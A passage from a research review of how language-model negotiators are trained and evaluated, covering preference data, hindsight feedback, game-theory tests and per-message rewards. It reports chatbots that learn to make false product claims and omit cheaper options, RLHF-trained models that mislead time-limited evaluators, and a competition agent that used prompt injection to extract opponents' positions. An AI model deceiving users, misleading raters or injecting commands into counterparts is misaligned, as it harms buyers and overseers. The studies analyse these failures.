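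The raters influenced only how much getting the right item mattered overall. The text-similarity model determined how close each substitute was, giving the film camera 0.57 and the action camera 0.59. Under the fitted score, receiving the digital camera instead of the DSLR is as bad for the buyer as paying about $15 more for the DSLR. A photographer might consider that penalty far too small, but the survey had no direct question about it.

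### Walking away and other omitted goals

A usable bargaining goal must specify when no deal is better than a deal. The survey description covers pairs of purchases that differ in price or item, and does not mention failed negotiations. Oh and colleagues instead score every failed negotiation as zero, following a convention in economics. The raters' choices therefore provide little evidence about when a buyer should leave without a deal.

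This choice has a large effect because getting the wanted item adds 1.10 to the score at any price. Buying the DSLR at the buyer's limit of $500 brings no profit but scores 1.40. At the full asking price of $550, the buyer loses $50 and still scores 1.10, because CS cannot fall below zero. Even without that floor, the score would be about 0.60, which is better than walking away. The buyer's prompt forbids spending more than the limit, but the score does not enforce this rule, whereas Bergemann and colleagues' model enforces such a limit with a utility of minus infinity.

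The formula also omits everything about the other person. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006), in *What Do People Value When They Negotiate?*, asked people what mattered to them in negotiations and grouped the answers into feelings about the terms of the deal, oneself, the process and the relationship. A buyer may want to feel competent, be heard or stay on good terms with a neighbour. In a follow-up, Curhan and colleagues found that new employees' feelings about their job-offer negotiations predicted job satisfaction a year later, while the economic value of the offers did not.

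The person whose money and relationship are at stake should decide whether goodwill is worth paying $5 more, and the MERIT raters had neither at stake. A developer could ask users how much they would pay for goodwill instead of inferring it from a preference for polite dialogue.

### Prompting and fine-tuning with the raters' choices

Without changing the model's weights, Oh and colleagues first put the fitted formula in the buyer's prompt and told the model to maximise it while estimating the seller's hidden cost. Compared with a prompt that only asked the model to reason before acting, average profit per attempt rose from $22.5 to $30.7 for GPT-5.1, from $14.4 to $24.1 for DeepSeek-v3.2 and from $6.1 to $19.6 for Sonnet 4.5, while the deal rate hardly changed. The new prompt improved profit as well as the new metric.

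The human-derived weights may have contributed little to the benefit. In another test, GPT-4o scored 1.12 with the ordinary prompt, 1.61 with the MERIT prompt, and 1.64 with a prompt that left out the formula and told it to consider the seller's likely cost, flexibility and reactions. Another model drafted this third prompt after reading MERIT-guided dialogues, so the two approaches are related. Still, thinking about the seller appears to account for much of the benefit.

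The profit figures also show that the MERIT score favors closing deals. One baseline method raises the buyer's offers on a fixed schedule, from half the budget to all of it. With this method, GPT-5.1 reached a deal only half the time but earned $25.1 per attempt, compared with $22.5 with the ordinary prompt. Its MERIT score was nevertheless lower with the fixed schedule (1.42) than with the ordinary prompt (1.85).

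In the fine-tuning experiment, the researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model, to reproduce the buyer's reasoning, messages and actions in dialogues that people had preferred. They used supervised imitation, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The training negotiations involved GPT and Gemini models and allowed deception. The researchers then tested the fine-tuned model against a DeepSeek-v3.2 seller in all nine market settings.

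| gpt-oss-20b buyer | One item: MERIT | One item: deal rate | Several items: MERIT | Several items: deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.325 | 89.3% | 0.986 | 65.3% |
| MERIT prompt | 1.413 | 91.3% | 1.410 | 86.6% |
| Fine-tuned on preferred dialogues | 1.332 | 89.6% | 1.459 | 93.1% |

Fine-tuning made almost no difference with one item for sale but raised the score by 0.47 with several. Most of that increase came from closing more deals. The score per completed deal (the score divided by the deal rate) rose only from about 1.51 to 1.57. Had it not changed, the higher deal rate alone would have produced about 0.42 of the 0.47 increase. The results for this model do not include profit, so they do not show how many of the extra deals were worth making.

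Oh and colleagues attribute the results to human negotiation strategies, but language models wrote the dialogues and people only chose between them. The comparison also does not include a model trained on all the dialogues or on only the rejected ones. The fine-tuned model may have improved because it imitated stronger models, regardless of which dialogues the raters preferred. Separating these explanations would require training on equal amounts of preferred and unfiltered dialogue.

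### Judging a move from its result

In the camera example from the survey, each dialogue ends with a summary of the item and price, so a rater can choose the $450 deal over the $500 deal without understanding how either buyer got there. In the $500 dialogue, the buyer says it can't go above $500, and the seller then agrees to exactly that price. Revealing the limit probably made the buyer pay more, but the rater's choice shows only that the dialogue as a whole was worse.

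Another AgoraBench dialogue shows how hard it can be to judge the moves themselves. GPT-4o-mini offers $480 for a camera, and the seller refuses. The model then lowers its offer to $475 and $450 before returning to $480, which the seller now accepts. Oh and colleagues classify this pattern as irrational, since buyers normally raise their offers as talks proceed. But the lower offers may have helped persuade the seller or made no difference, and one transcript is not enough to tell which.

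Opening first also had mixed effects. With the seller's asking price at $520, Gemini 1.5 Pro, as the buyer, paid an average of $423 when it opened and $432 when the seller did. Gemini 1.5 Flash paid an average of $486 when it opened and $476 when the seller did. A rater who believes that buyers should open would be right about Pro but wrong about Flash, so the rater has to know how the negotiator will use the move to rate it correctly.

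Researchers could test raters' judgement by stopping a negotiation after an offer, asking people to rate that offer, and then continuing the negotiation many times against different sellers. They could then compare the ratings with the average results. Raters in the MERIT survey read finished dialogues, so the survey does not test their judgement in this way.

### Foresight and hindsight in shopping advice

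In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how raters judge a chatbot's advice before or after learning what it led to. The chatbot helps a customer choose between three products whose features only the chatbot can see. The customer decides whether to buy, and the quality of the advice depends on that decision. The customer and the chatbot do not haggle over a price, but the rater's difficulty is similar to that in bargaining.

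The analysis distinguishes two estimates of how well the customer will do. In simplified form, with s standing for a possible state of the world, they are:

foresight value = Σ b(s)·U(s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s)·U(s)

U(s) is the customer's expected utility in that state. The probabilities b(s) are the rater's beliefs after the conversation, so the chatbot can influence them. The probabilities w(s) come from a world model, a separate simulation of what is likely to happen that does not use the chatbot's claims as evidence.

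Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot falsely claims that one of the three available sets has it. The customer buys that set. Let a suitable purchase be worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the rater is 90 per cent sure that the claim is true, the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the hindsight value is −1. An honest answer would lead to no purchase, worth 0, so only training on foresight values rewards the lie. The world model need not be perfect. If it wrongly gives the television a 20 per cent chance of having 8K, the hindsight value is still −0.6, and the chatbot cannot raise it by making the claim more convincingly.

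Lang and colleagues study partial observation, in which raters cannot see everything that has already happened, whereas Liang and colleagues focus on raters' mistaken predictions of what will happen next. Liang and colleagues also prove that as the period of hindsight gets longer, an idealised rater's choices approach those of a rater who sees the entire future. A long enough period is easier to provide for a one-off sale than for general advice, because the sale ends with an agreed price or no deal. It is harder to provide if the buyer and seller may meet again.

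### What happened when raters saw the outcome

Liang and colleagues ran the experiment in three settings: an online shop, restaurant recommendations and course advice. Each option had a price and eight features, and the chatbot's information sometimes left a feature unspecified. In the shop, a customer who bought an unsuitable item received a utility of −1. For a suitable item, the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying more than necessary lowered it.

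The training feedback came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from people. The model played the customer, made the purchase, simulated the outcome and chose which of two stores had given more satisfactory service. For each setting, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and used them to train smaller Llama models as chatbots with either PPO or DPO. Under immediate feedback, the simulated customer compared the stores before it was shown the outcome. Under partial hindsight, it was first shown whether the item it had bought met its requirement.

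The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate feedback progressed, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. With PPO, utility ended at −0.71, which means that at least 71 per cent of simulated customers bought something unsuitable. On average, customers would have done better by leaving the shop, yet they gave the chatbot nearly perfect ratings. Partial hindsight made utility positive. With PPO, it was 0.12 even when the researchers simulated outcomes with the small chatbot's own underlying model.

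In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Option A had 8K and cost $1,860, and option C had 8K and cost $1,438. Option B cost $1,010, but its resolution was unspecified. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight correctly recommended C.

Partial hindsight doesn't show raters the alternatives a chatbot left out, a weakness that also matters for bargaining. In another example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the one at $950. The customer bought it, and it met the requirement, so a rater who learns only about the purchased item has no reason to object.

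The same can happen when a bicycle buyer with a limit of 50 settles at 48. A rater who knows only the final price and the buyer's limit cannot tell that the seller would have accepted 40, so to judge the deal in hindsight, the rater also needs to know the seller's limit.

### Whether people noticed the bad advice

Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants and gave each one of ten shopping scenarios. Half the participants dealt with a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half with one trained on partial hindsight, both based on Llama-3-8B. Participants could ask about the feature they needed and the price, and the chatbot answered with replies generated in advance. They rated the service from 1 to 5, then learned whether their purchase had the feature they needed and rated the service again. Buyers could also return the item, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

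| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before learning the outcome, although one led to much worse purchases. After they learned it, their ratings of the two differed clearly. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first rating had no significant correlation with true utility. These participants knew what they wanted because the researchers had given them an explicit requirement, but they lacked the information to tell whether the advice would satisfy it.

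Participants had little chance to detect the problem, because the chatbot was their only source of information about the hidden features. Each participant also rated only one conversation, so they couldn't notice that two chatbots made conflicting claims. The study therefore shows what happens when raters cannot check an answer, but not how well a careful rater would do with access to reviews or a specification sheet.

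A separate check compared the simulated rater with people. Thirty participants judged each of ten scenarios, and the model's preferred store matched the majority choice every time. Its purchasing decisions matched people's 95 per cent of the time. These results suggest the simulated rater was a reasonable substitute in this shop, but ten scenarios are a small sample. A model that agreed with the majority only 75 per cent of the time would still match all ten about once in eighteen attempts. Majority votes also leave out disagreements between individual raters, which ordinary preference data would include.

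People may revise their ratings outside experiments too. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, used a browser extension to follow eight people's everyday use of chatbots for two weeks. The extension asked for ratings after a conversation and again when a related email appeared, 44 hours later on average. Participants lowered their trust ratings for 32 of the 71 conversations they rated twice and raised them for 8. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed.

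The change in trust had a p-value of 0.045, which is weak evidence because the researchers tested five kinds of rating in a very small group. Most conversations were about homework, and a related email did not necessarily mean that the person had acted on the advice. The study supports the claim that later information can change a rating, but it does not estimate how often this would happen in negotiations.

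### Convincing errors and false claims

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found a similar problem in tasks where the answer could, in principle, be checked. Human evaluators had between three and ten minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. Preference training made the models more convincing without making them more accurate. After this training, evaluators approved incorrect answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task.

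This work used older models, and its error rates may not apply to current ones. It still adds to the shopping study because its evaluators had material to check the answers against, and this was not enough when they had little time and the model had learned to present errors persuasively. Someone rating a long negotiation transcript may have a similar problem, particularly if the buyer gives a fluent explanation for a bad concession.

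Bargaining adds another difficulty, since either party may lie. If a seller claims to have another buyer willing to pay 48, for example, the rater must decide whether the model should raise its offer. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of many experiments in which people tried to tell lies from truths without special aids. The participants were right 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They correctly identified 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies.

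If half of all claims about rival buyers are false, a rater with this accuracy who believes a claim will be right about 53.5 per cent of the time. The experiments mostly involved people speaking, so the figure may differ for written negotiations, where a rater can check for contradictions but cannot hear the seller's voice. A rater who relies on general impressions would still have little basis for rewarding a buyer for believing the seller.

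## Tests of released models in bargaining and games

Most chat models get no special training in bargaining, but people already use them to negotiate. Tests of these models measure how well they predict people, how well they play, and how cooperative they sound, and a model can do well on any one of these without the other two. For example, if a seller turns down 44 for the bicycle, a model predicts people well if it predicted the refusal. It plays well if its next move leads to a good price or a sensible exit, and it sounds cooperative if it thanks the seller for considering the offer.

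### Predicting what people choose

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of open-weight models, each with a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. Post-training here usually means supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, followed by preference training.

The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game: dividing a sum of money, negotiating a price, deciding whether to trust a seller's recommendation, and repeated games with two options per round. One of the repeated games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In most of the other games, which came from a collection called GLEE, people were playing against language models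 without knowing it.

For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history up to that point, and recorded the probability it assigned to "accept" or "reject" as the next word. They then correlated these probabilities with people's choices. The base model had the higher correlation in 213 of 235 usable comparisons, and the post-trained model in 22. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation was 0.22 for models with under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. When both models in a pair received the same prompt format, the base model still had the higher correlation about five times as often as the post-trained model, so formatting does not explain the result.

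The comparisons are not all independent, since 97 of them involve Alibaba's Qwen models. However, the base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest model families.

Post-trained models did better than base models when there was no history to take into account. In the first round of bargaining, they won 61 comparisons and base models won 32, but from the second round onwards base models won 82 to 4. Post-trained models also won 57 to 14 on a separate set of games played only once, and 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. These wins suggest that post-training did not simply damage the models' knowledge of human behaviour, since such damage should have made them do worse on these tests too.

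Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts models' predictions towards normative behaviour, meaning how people ought to act according to a theory or social standard. In the one-shot games, the predictions had an average correlation with Nash equilibrium of 0.41 for post-trained models and 0.28 for base models. This shift improved the predictions because people's own choices also followed the equilibrium fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.62. In longer games, people retaliate, return favours and hold grudges, and normative predictions miss much of this behaviour.

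Shapira and colleagues distinguish between predicting people's choices and playing well, and they measured only prediction, so their results do not show that post-trained models play worse. Suppose a seller makes a final offer of 49 to a buyer whose limit is 50. Accepting gains the buyer 1 and refusing gains nothing. If 90 per cent of people accept after a friendly conversation but only 50 per cent after an insulting one, a model that expects everyone to accept will predict poorly. But if the same model were the buyer in a one-off sale, accepting would be the better choice.

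Their word "normative" also covers two standards that can conflict. They argue that preference training favours answers raters see as cooperative and fair, but they measure closeness to Nash equilibrium. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is to defect, which few raters would call cooperative. The higher correlation with equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that post-training made the models agreeable.

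### Play before and after post-training

In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested seven families of open models with up to about 8 billion parameters, including OLMo 3, SmolLM2, and Llama 3.1 with its Tülu 3 descendants. They tested each family at three stages: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and a later version trained on preferences or another reward. Copies of the same model played each other for 200 rounds in seven social dilemmas, where individual and group interests conflict.

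The table shows how often the models chose the cooperative action when they could see the last 40 rounds. Each row uses the payoffs most favourable to cooperation and averages across the seven families.

| Game | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared fund | 59.8% | 43.2% | 42.2% |
| Restraint in using a common resource | 68.0% | 31.4% | 23.6% |
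| Paying to benefit others | 54.3% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Volunteering for a task that needs one person | 80.6% | 51.9% | 46.0% |
| Joining a project that needs enough members | 87.2% | 80.8% | 85.2% |

Cooperation in these games fell with post-training, whereas it should have risen if post-training mainly made models accommodating. Most of the drop came with supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. The last training stage also varied between model families, and in some it may not have used human preferences at all. The experiment therefore gives little reason to attribute most of the drop to preference training.

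The decline in cooperation reduced the models' average gain. In the third game, a player who contributes gives up c, and two others receive benefits worth 2.4c in total. If everyone contributes, each player gains 1.4c per round. The average gain is about 0.76c at a cooperation rate of 54.3 per cent, but only 0.16c at 11.7 per cent. The prompt gave a 99 per cent chance of another round, so players had good reason to keep cooperating. A player who withholds a contribution once saves c, but loses 1.4c in every later round if cooperation then collapses.

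Post-trained models cooperated less when they could see more of the game's history. Extending the visible record from 2 rounds to 40 lowered cooperation by about 8 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and about 11 after the last training stage, compared with about 1 point for base models. Liu, Du and colleagues call this decline the memory curse. It is consistent with copies of a model reacting to each other's defections, but the averages do not establish the mechanism.

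The base models' higher cooperation rates may not reflect skill. In the third game, their rate stayed between 53 and 54 per cent as the benefit to others fell from 2.4c to 1.1c, so the payoffs may have had little effect on their choices. Post-trained models responded slightly more to the change. Post-trained models also made higher, more cooperative claims than base models in the Traveler's Dilemma, where each player claims an amount of money and the lower claimant receives a bonus at the other's expense. No single tendency towards cooperation or selfishness fits all seven games.

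In self-play, changing the model also changes its opponent, so these results do not show how each version would perform against the same opponent. The games also do not involve haggling over a price. A comparable experiment on bargaining would need to test each version of a model against the same set of sellers.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Predicting how a seller will respond is useful only if the buyer adapts its offers to the prediction. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, studied this adaptation by having two copies of Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model, negotiate a car sale. They repeated the main experiments with DeepSeek-R1, also from 2025.

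The deal covered ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Randomly drawn weights set how much each side valued each term. In some negotiations, one or both sides also received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement and scored each side's result from 0, the point at which it would walk away, to 1, its ideal contract.

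The researchers used another language model to extract the models' beliefs from their written reasoning, such as "the seller wants a higher price", and check them against the true weights. A belief counted as correct if the term was among the other side's five most important and the direction was right. By the middle of the negotiation, accuracy for informed buyers exceeded roughly 0.7. Uninformed buyers and sellers also did better than chance, so the models could infer some preferences from conversation. The high accuracy of informed models is less impressive because their prompts contained the answers.

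Sellers who received the list did not get a better deal in either experiment. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719, while the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, a measure of the noise in the estimate. The seller's loss is less than twice its standard error and may be due to chance. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer's gain was almost the same and the seller's loss was smaller.

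Sellers often gave up terms without getting anything in return. When the two sides wanted different options for features such as the interior or warranty, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Cosentino and colleagues found that the average price differed by less than $1,000 between deals in which the seller gave way on the interior or car model and deals in which the buyer did. A competent seller might have asked for a higher price in exchange. The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

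They also measured whether a model gained on its own priorities in the same turn that it moved towards the other side. On average, the gain was close to zero or negative. This is weaker evidence of poor bargaining than it appears, because any negotiator who opens with an ambitious price and then makes concessions will have turns with negative gains. The informed seller's failure to do better overall is stronger evidence.

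The information helped the models find mutually beneficial deals, but the seller did not get a larger share. When both sides had the lists, their combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148. In a separate experiment, informed negotiators also reached contracts closer to the Pareto frontier, the set of deals that cannot be improved for one side without hurting the other.

Telling the models to plan explicit trades did not solve the problem. Before each offer, they had to name something to give up and something to demand in return. Among informed pairs, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13 to 20 per cent, and contracts came no closer to the frontier. In one exchange, the two sides made offers that were each sensible but did not build on each other. The buyer offered a different down payment in return for a $7,000 allowance on an old car, and the seller offered free accessories if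 the allowance went back to $5,000.

The prompts may have caused some of the accommodation. They included instructions to maximise the model's own results, but also the line "Making a deal is important!" and an instruction to consider reasonable offers seriously. The walk-away point was the worst contract within a party's permitted range, so refusing a deal was almost never the right choice. The experiment also did not include a base model, so it shows a gap between what two post-trained models know and how they bargain, but does not identify which training stage caused it.

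### Warmth and dominance in the negotiation competition

Instructions can change how agreeable a negotiating model is without retraining it. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent used GPT-4o-mini, and the agents played each other in about 120,000 negotiations. One scenario was the sale of a chair, where a better price for one side is worse for the other. The other two, an apartment rental and a job offer, involved several issues to negotiate and allowed both sides to gain from trades.

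GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and competitive tactics). The researchers then estimated how these scores related to the results.

Warmer agents closed more deals. In the chair sale, with dominance at zero, the fitted model predicts a deal in 55 per cent of negotiations at a warmth of 0 and 73 per cent at 100. In the scenarios with several issues, agents scored about 130 points more for each additional 50 points of warmth when failed negotiations were included. Among completed deals, they scored about 30 points less for the same difference in warmth, or less than 2 per cent of a typical score. Warmer agents did better overall because having fewer failed negotiations more than made up for slightly worse terms.

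The chair sale provides less support for this trade-off. Warmth had no statistically significant relationship with value claimed, whether or not the calculation included failed negotiations, and neither did dominance. In the scenarios with several issues, dominant agents earned somewhat more when they reached a deal, but the two sides' combined value was slightly lower. The abstract's general statement that dominant agents claim more value is therefore based on these scenarios.

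The other agents also rated warm agents more highly, using a questionnaire based on the work of Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu. In the chair sale, 100 more points of warmth was associated with a rating about 0.5 higher across all negotiations, but only 0.02 higher among completed deals. The ratings seem to have depended much more on reaching a deal than on a friendly manner.

These estimates do not isolate the effect of friendliness, because people who wrote warm instructions may also have included other advice. Warmth and dominance together explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in individual results. The scoring also looks unreliable in places. One set of instructions received 85 for dominance even though it told the agent to act like a therapist, build rapport above all else and agree with every criticism.

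Two of the most successful entries suggest that preparation and security matter as well. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made opponents reveal their bargaining positions. Its counterparts rated it among the worst 4 per cent of agents. The best all-round agent analysed its goals, limits and likely opponent before negotiating, and protected this analysis from the other side. It ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for counterpart ratings, so an agent could be well liked and still claim a large share, at least with GPT-4o-mini. The injection attack also shows that a capable opponent could badly exploit the same model, a weakness that may not appear in average results against ordinary agents.

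Polite agents can still bargain weakly. In *SidConArena* (2026), a trading game in which several language models exchange resources, one agent held a scarce token that more than one other agent wanted. It accepted the first offer as reasonable instead of asking for competing bids. The researchers found this pattern by reading selected games, so the example does not show how common it is. It also does not show that a less polite agent would have waited.

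### The sycophancy explanation

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with someone or tell them what they want to hear, even when another answer would be more accurate or useful. Earlier research links it partly to preference data in which raters favour agreeable replies. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, suggest that sycophancy may also lead models to concede too early in negotiations.

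Their experiments draw on mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested participants to good outcomes. They tested two models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, with 30 trials in each condition. In the main task, two copies of a model divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One copy valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Giving each copy all of its preferred good produces the maximum total value, 400. Splitting both goods evenly produces 300, or 75 per cent of the maximum.

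The agents negotiated in free conversation, with a fixed format for offers, or with both that format and software that checked each message against the rules. The table shows the average value created as a share of the maximum, counting only negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75.3% | 76.1% |
| Fixed format | 75.8% | 83.5% |
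| Fixed format with checking | 78.2% | 82.8% |

Every negotiation with a fixed format ended in a deal. Checking made the results more consistent but changed the average only slightly, raising it for one model and lowering it for the other.

A second experiment used a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Under this rule, bidders can do no better than bid what the item is worth to them. With both models, the bidder who valued the item most always won. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid matched the true value of 90 in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B's did so only once and ranged from 75 to 100. If the rival bid its own value of 65, all of these bids would have won at the same price, so the errors would not have affected the outcome. A third experiment, in which three agents allocated tasks, succeeded in only one of 24 trials, and the researchers suspect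 a flaw in its design.

The results near 75 per cent in free conversation might suggest that the agents settled for even splits to be agreeable. But with these values, if the first agent receives a units of A and b units of B, the total value is

2a + b + (100 − a) + 2(100 − b) = 300 + a − b.

The measure cannot distinguish an even split from a deal in which one agent surrenders everything, because both give 300. The results also do not include when or how much each side conceded, so they do not show that anyone conceded early.

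Other explanations fit the results at least as well as sycophancy. In free conversation, the instructions asked for a division that both sides found acceptable and did not tell the agents to look for beneficial trades, so an even split is a natural response. Llama 4 Scout also did better with a fixed format, with no change in its training. This shows that the negotiating rules had a substantial effect, though it doesn't rule out sycophancy. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their experiments did not test the sycophancy explanation.

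Limited ability could also lead to poor deals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, found that more capable models captured more of the available surplus and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off. A weak model may agree to pay 53 for a bicycle worth 50 to it because it has lost track of its limit, and the transcript may look the same as if it had been trying to please the seller.

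Models also differ in how they concede. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that GPT-4.1-nano tended to favour sellers, while GPT-4o-mini favoured buyers. The models used active listening and empathetic questions in less than 5 per cent of their strategies, compared with 30 per cent for people. A general tendency to please the other side would not easily explain these differences.

The same model can also bargain more firmly when it can consult a user during the negotiation. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Some agents had only written instructions, while others could consult a simulated user. Those that could consult a user earned 13.7 per cent more on average and usually bargained more aggressively. The gain for Claude Sonnet 5 was only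 1.7 per cent and not statistically significant.

When the user was present but gave only neutral replies, the gain disappeared. The gain therefore probably came from what the user told the agent, since having someone to please was not enough to produce it. The experiment is also a useful template for testing sycophancy, because Pan and colleagues kept the games and preferences fixed and changed only the user's involvement.

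A causal test would start with copies of one model after supervised fine-tuning. One copy would receive preference training on data that favour agreeable replies. Another would receive the same amount of training on data in which agreeable and disagreeable replies of equal quality win equally often. Repeating the training several times would help separate the effect of the data from chance. The researchers would then check, outside bargaining, that the first copy was more sycophantic, for example by testing whether it abandons correct answers when a user objects.

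Both copies would then negotiate with the same scripted sellers. Suppose a seller opens at 60 and lowers the price by 2 each time the buyer holds firm, stopping at 42. A buyer with a limit of 50 who accepts the first affordable price pays 50, but a patient buyer pays 42. The researchers would record the buyer's first concession and its size, whether the buyer revealed its limit, and the final price. Some sellers should refuse to go below 55, to test whether the buyer walks away. Others should leave after repeated refusals, so that holding out is not always rewarded.

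The test must also distinguish sycophancy from a failure to work out the best move. Before each move, researchers could ask a separate copy of the model what each available offer would earn and which is best. If the copy correctly answers that waiting is better but the buyer accepts anyway, the result fits the sycophancy explanation better than if the copy gets the calculation wrong.

The format of the seller's messages may also matter. Chat models learn to respond to a user, and sample code from Albayaydh and Zhao passes the opponent's messages to the model as user messages. Researchers could instead present them as quotations from an outside party. If the sycophantic copy then concedes less and the other copy hardly changes, that would be good evidence that the model's sycophancy toward users had extended to its opponent.

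## Training on human preferences and judges' scores

Training a model not to concede too early means making particular messages less likely. A rater or a judge model can score a finished negotiation, but the score does not show which message cost the model money. To turn a judgement of the whole interaction into a reward for each message, some researchers ask a judge model to assign the credit, some apply rules after the game ends, and some replay the conversation with a different message.

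### A language model in the rater's place

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that a prompted model could supply the reward. GPT-3 was the judge, and the learners were small reinforcement-learning agents rather than language models. After each game, a program converted the result into text and added it to a prompt that described the game and what the user wanted. GPT-3 then answered whether the result matched the user's wishes, and the agent received a reward of 1 for yes and 0 for no.

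One of the tasks was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and, if the other player refuses, neither gets anything. A user might want an agent that refuses any share below 30 per cent. GPT-3 could usually work out such a rule from ten labelled splits, or from a single split with a short explanation. When the single example had no explanation, its accuracy fell by an average of 32 per cent.

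In a longer task, the agent and a fixed partner divided books, hats and balls, which the two valued differently. The researchers wanted the agent to negotiate in one of four styles, and showed GPT-3 three example negotiations for each. GPT-3's labels matched the exact definition of the style 90 per cent of the time. Agents trained on those labels negotiated in the requested style in 80 per cent of cases, compared with 84 per cent for agents trained on the exact definition.

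The same judge could be used to train either strong or weak bargainers. Agents trained to be competitive finished 2.92 points ahead of their partner on average and reached a deal 88 per cent of the time. Agents trained to be push-overs finished 2.95 points behind and always reached a deal. In a pilot study with ten people, four asked for an accommodating style, such as polite or push-over, and another four asked for a tougher one, such as stubborn or competitive.

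However, recognising a competitive result only required checking who had more points, which a simple rule could also do. GPT-3 also evaluated each negotiation as a whole, so it did not have to identify which message had earned the points.

### A reward for each message

*SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model to assign credit to individual messages. Its training environment, Sotopia, puts two characters in a social situation and gives each a private goal, such as persuading a friend to watch a comedy. Few of these goals have a payoff that a rule could compute, so GPT-4o reads the finished conversation and scores from 0 to 10 how far a character achieved its goal. It also scores six other qualities, including whether the relationship improved, whether the character learned something and whether it kept its secrets.

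Training has five steps:

1. GPT-4o plays both characters in 100 scenarios. A judge gives each character a goal score G for the finished episode.
2. GPT-4o reads the whole dialogue again and gives each message a share A, from 0 to 1, for its contribution to the goal. The message's reward is r = G·A. The shares do not have to add up to 1.
3. The same procedure produces rewards for relationship and knowledge. The researchers rescale each of the three rewards to run from 0 to 1 and take their average.
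4. A reward model, built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, learns to predict this average from the message and the dialogue before it. Training minimises the squared error.
5. Another copy of Qwen2.5 first learns to imitate GPT-4o's dialogues and then trains with GRPO, using the reward model to score 16 candidates for each message.

This example uses invented figures to show how the numbers combine. A buyer who wants to pay 45 or less for a bicycle sends three messages and gets it for 44. The judge gives the episode 8 for the goal, 2 for the relationship and 5 for knowledge. Across the dataset, rewards range from 0 to 10 for goal and knowledge, and from 0 to 4 for relationship. Each table cell shows the share, the reward and the rescaled reward.

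| Buyer's message | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the tyres | 0 → 0 → 0 | 0.5 → 1 → 0.25 | 1 → 5 → 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mentions a rival offer of 48 and offers 43 | 1 → 8 → 0.8 | 0 → 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 → 0 | 0.27 |
| Accepts 44 and thanks the seller | 0.5 → 4 → 0.4 | 1 → 2 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 → 0 | 0.30 |

Scored on the goal alone, the message that brought the price down earns twice as much as the polite acceptance, but after averaging, the acceptance earns slightly more. GRPO compares only candidates for the same message, but averaging has the same effect there, so a warm offer of 46 could outscore a plain offer of 43.

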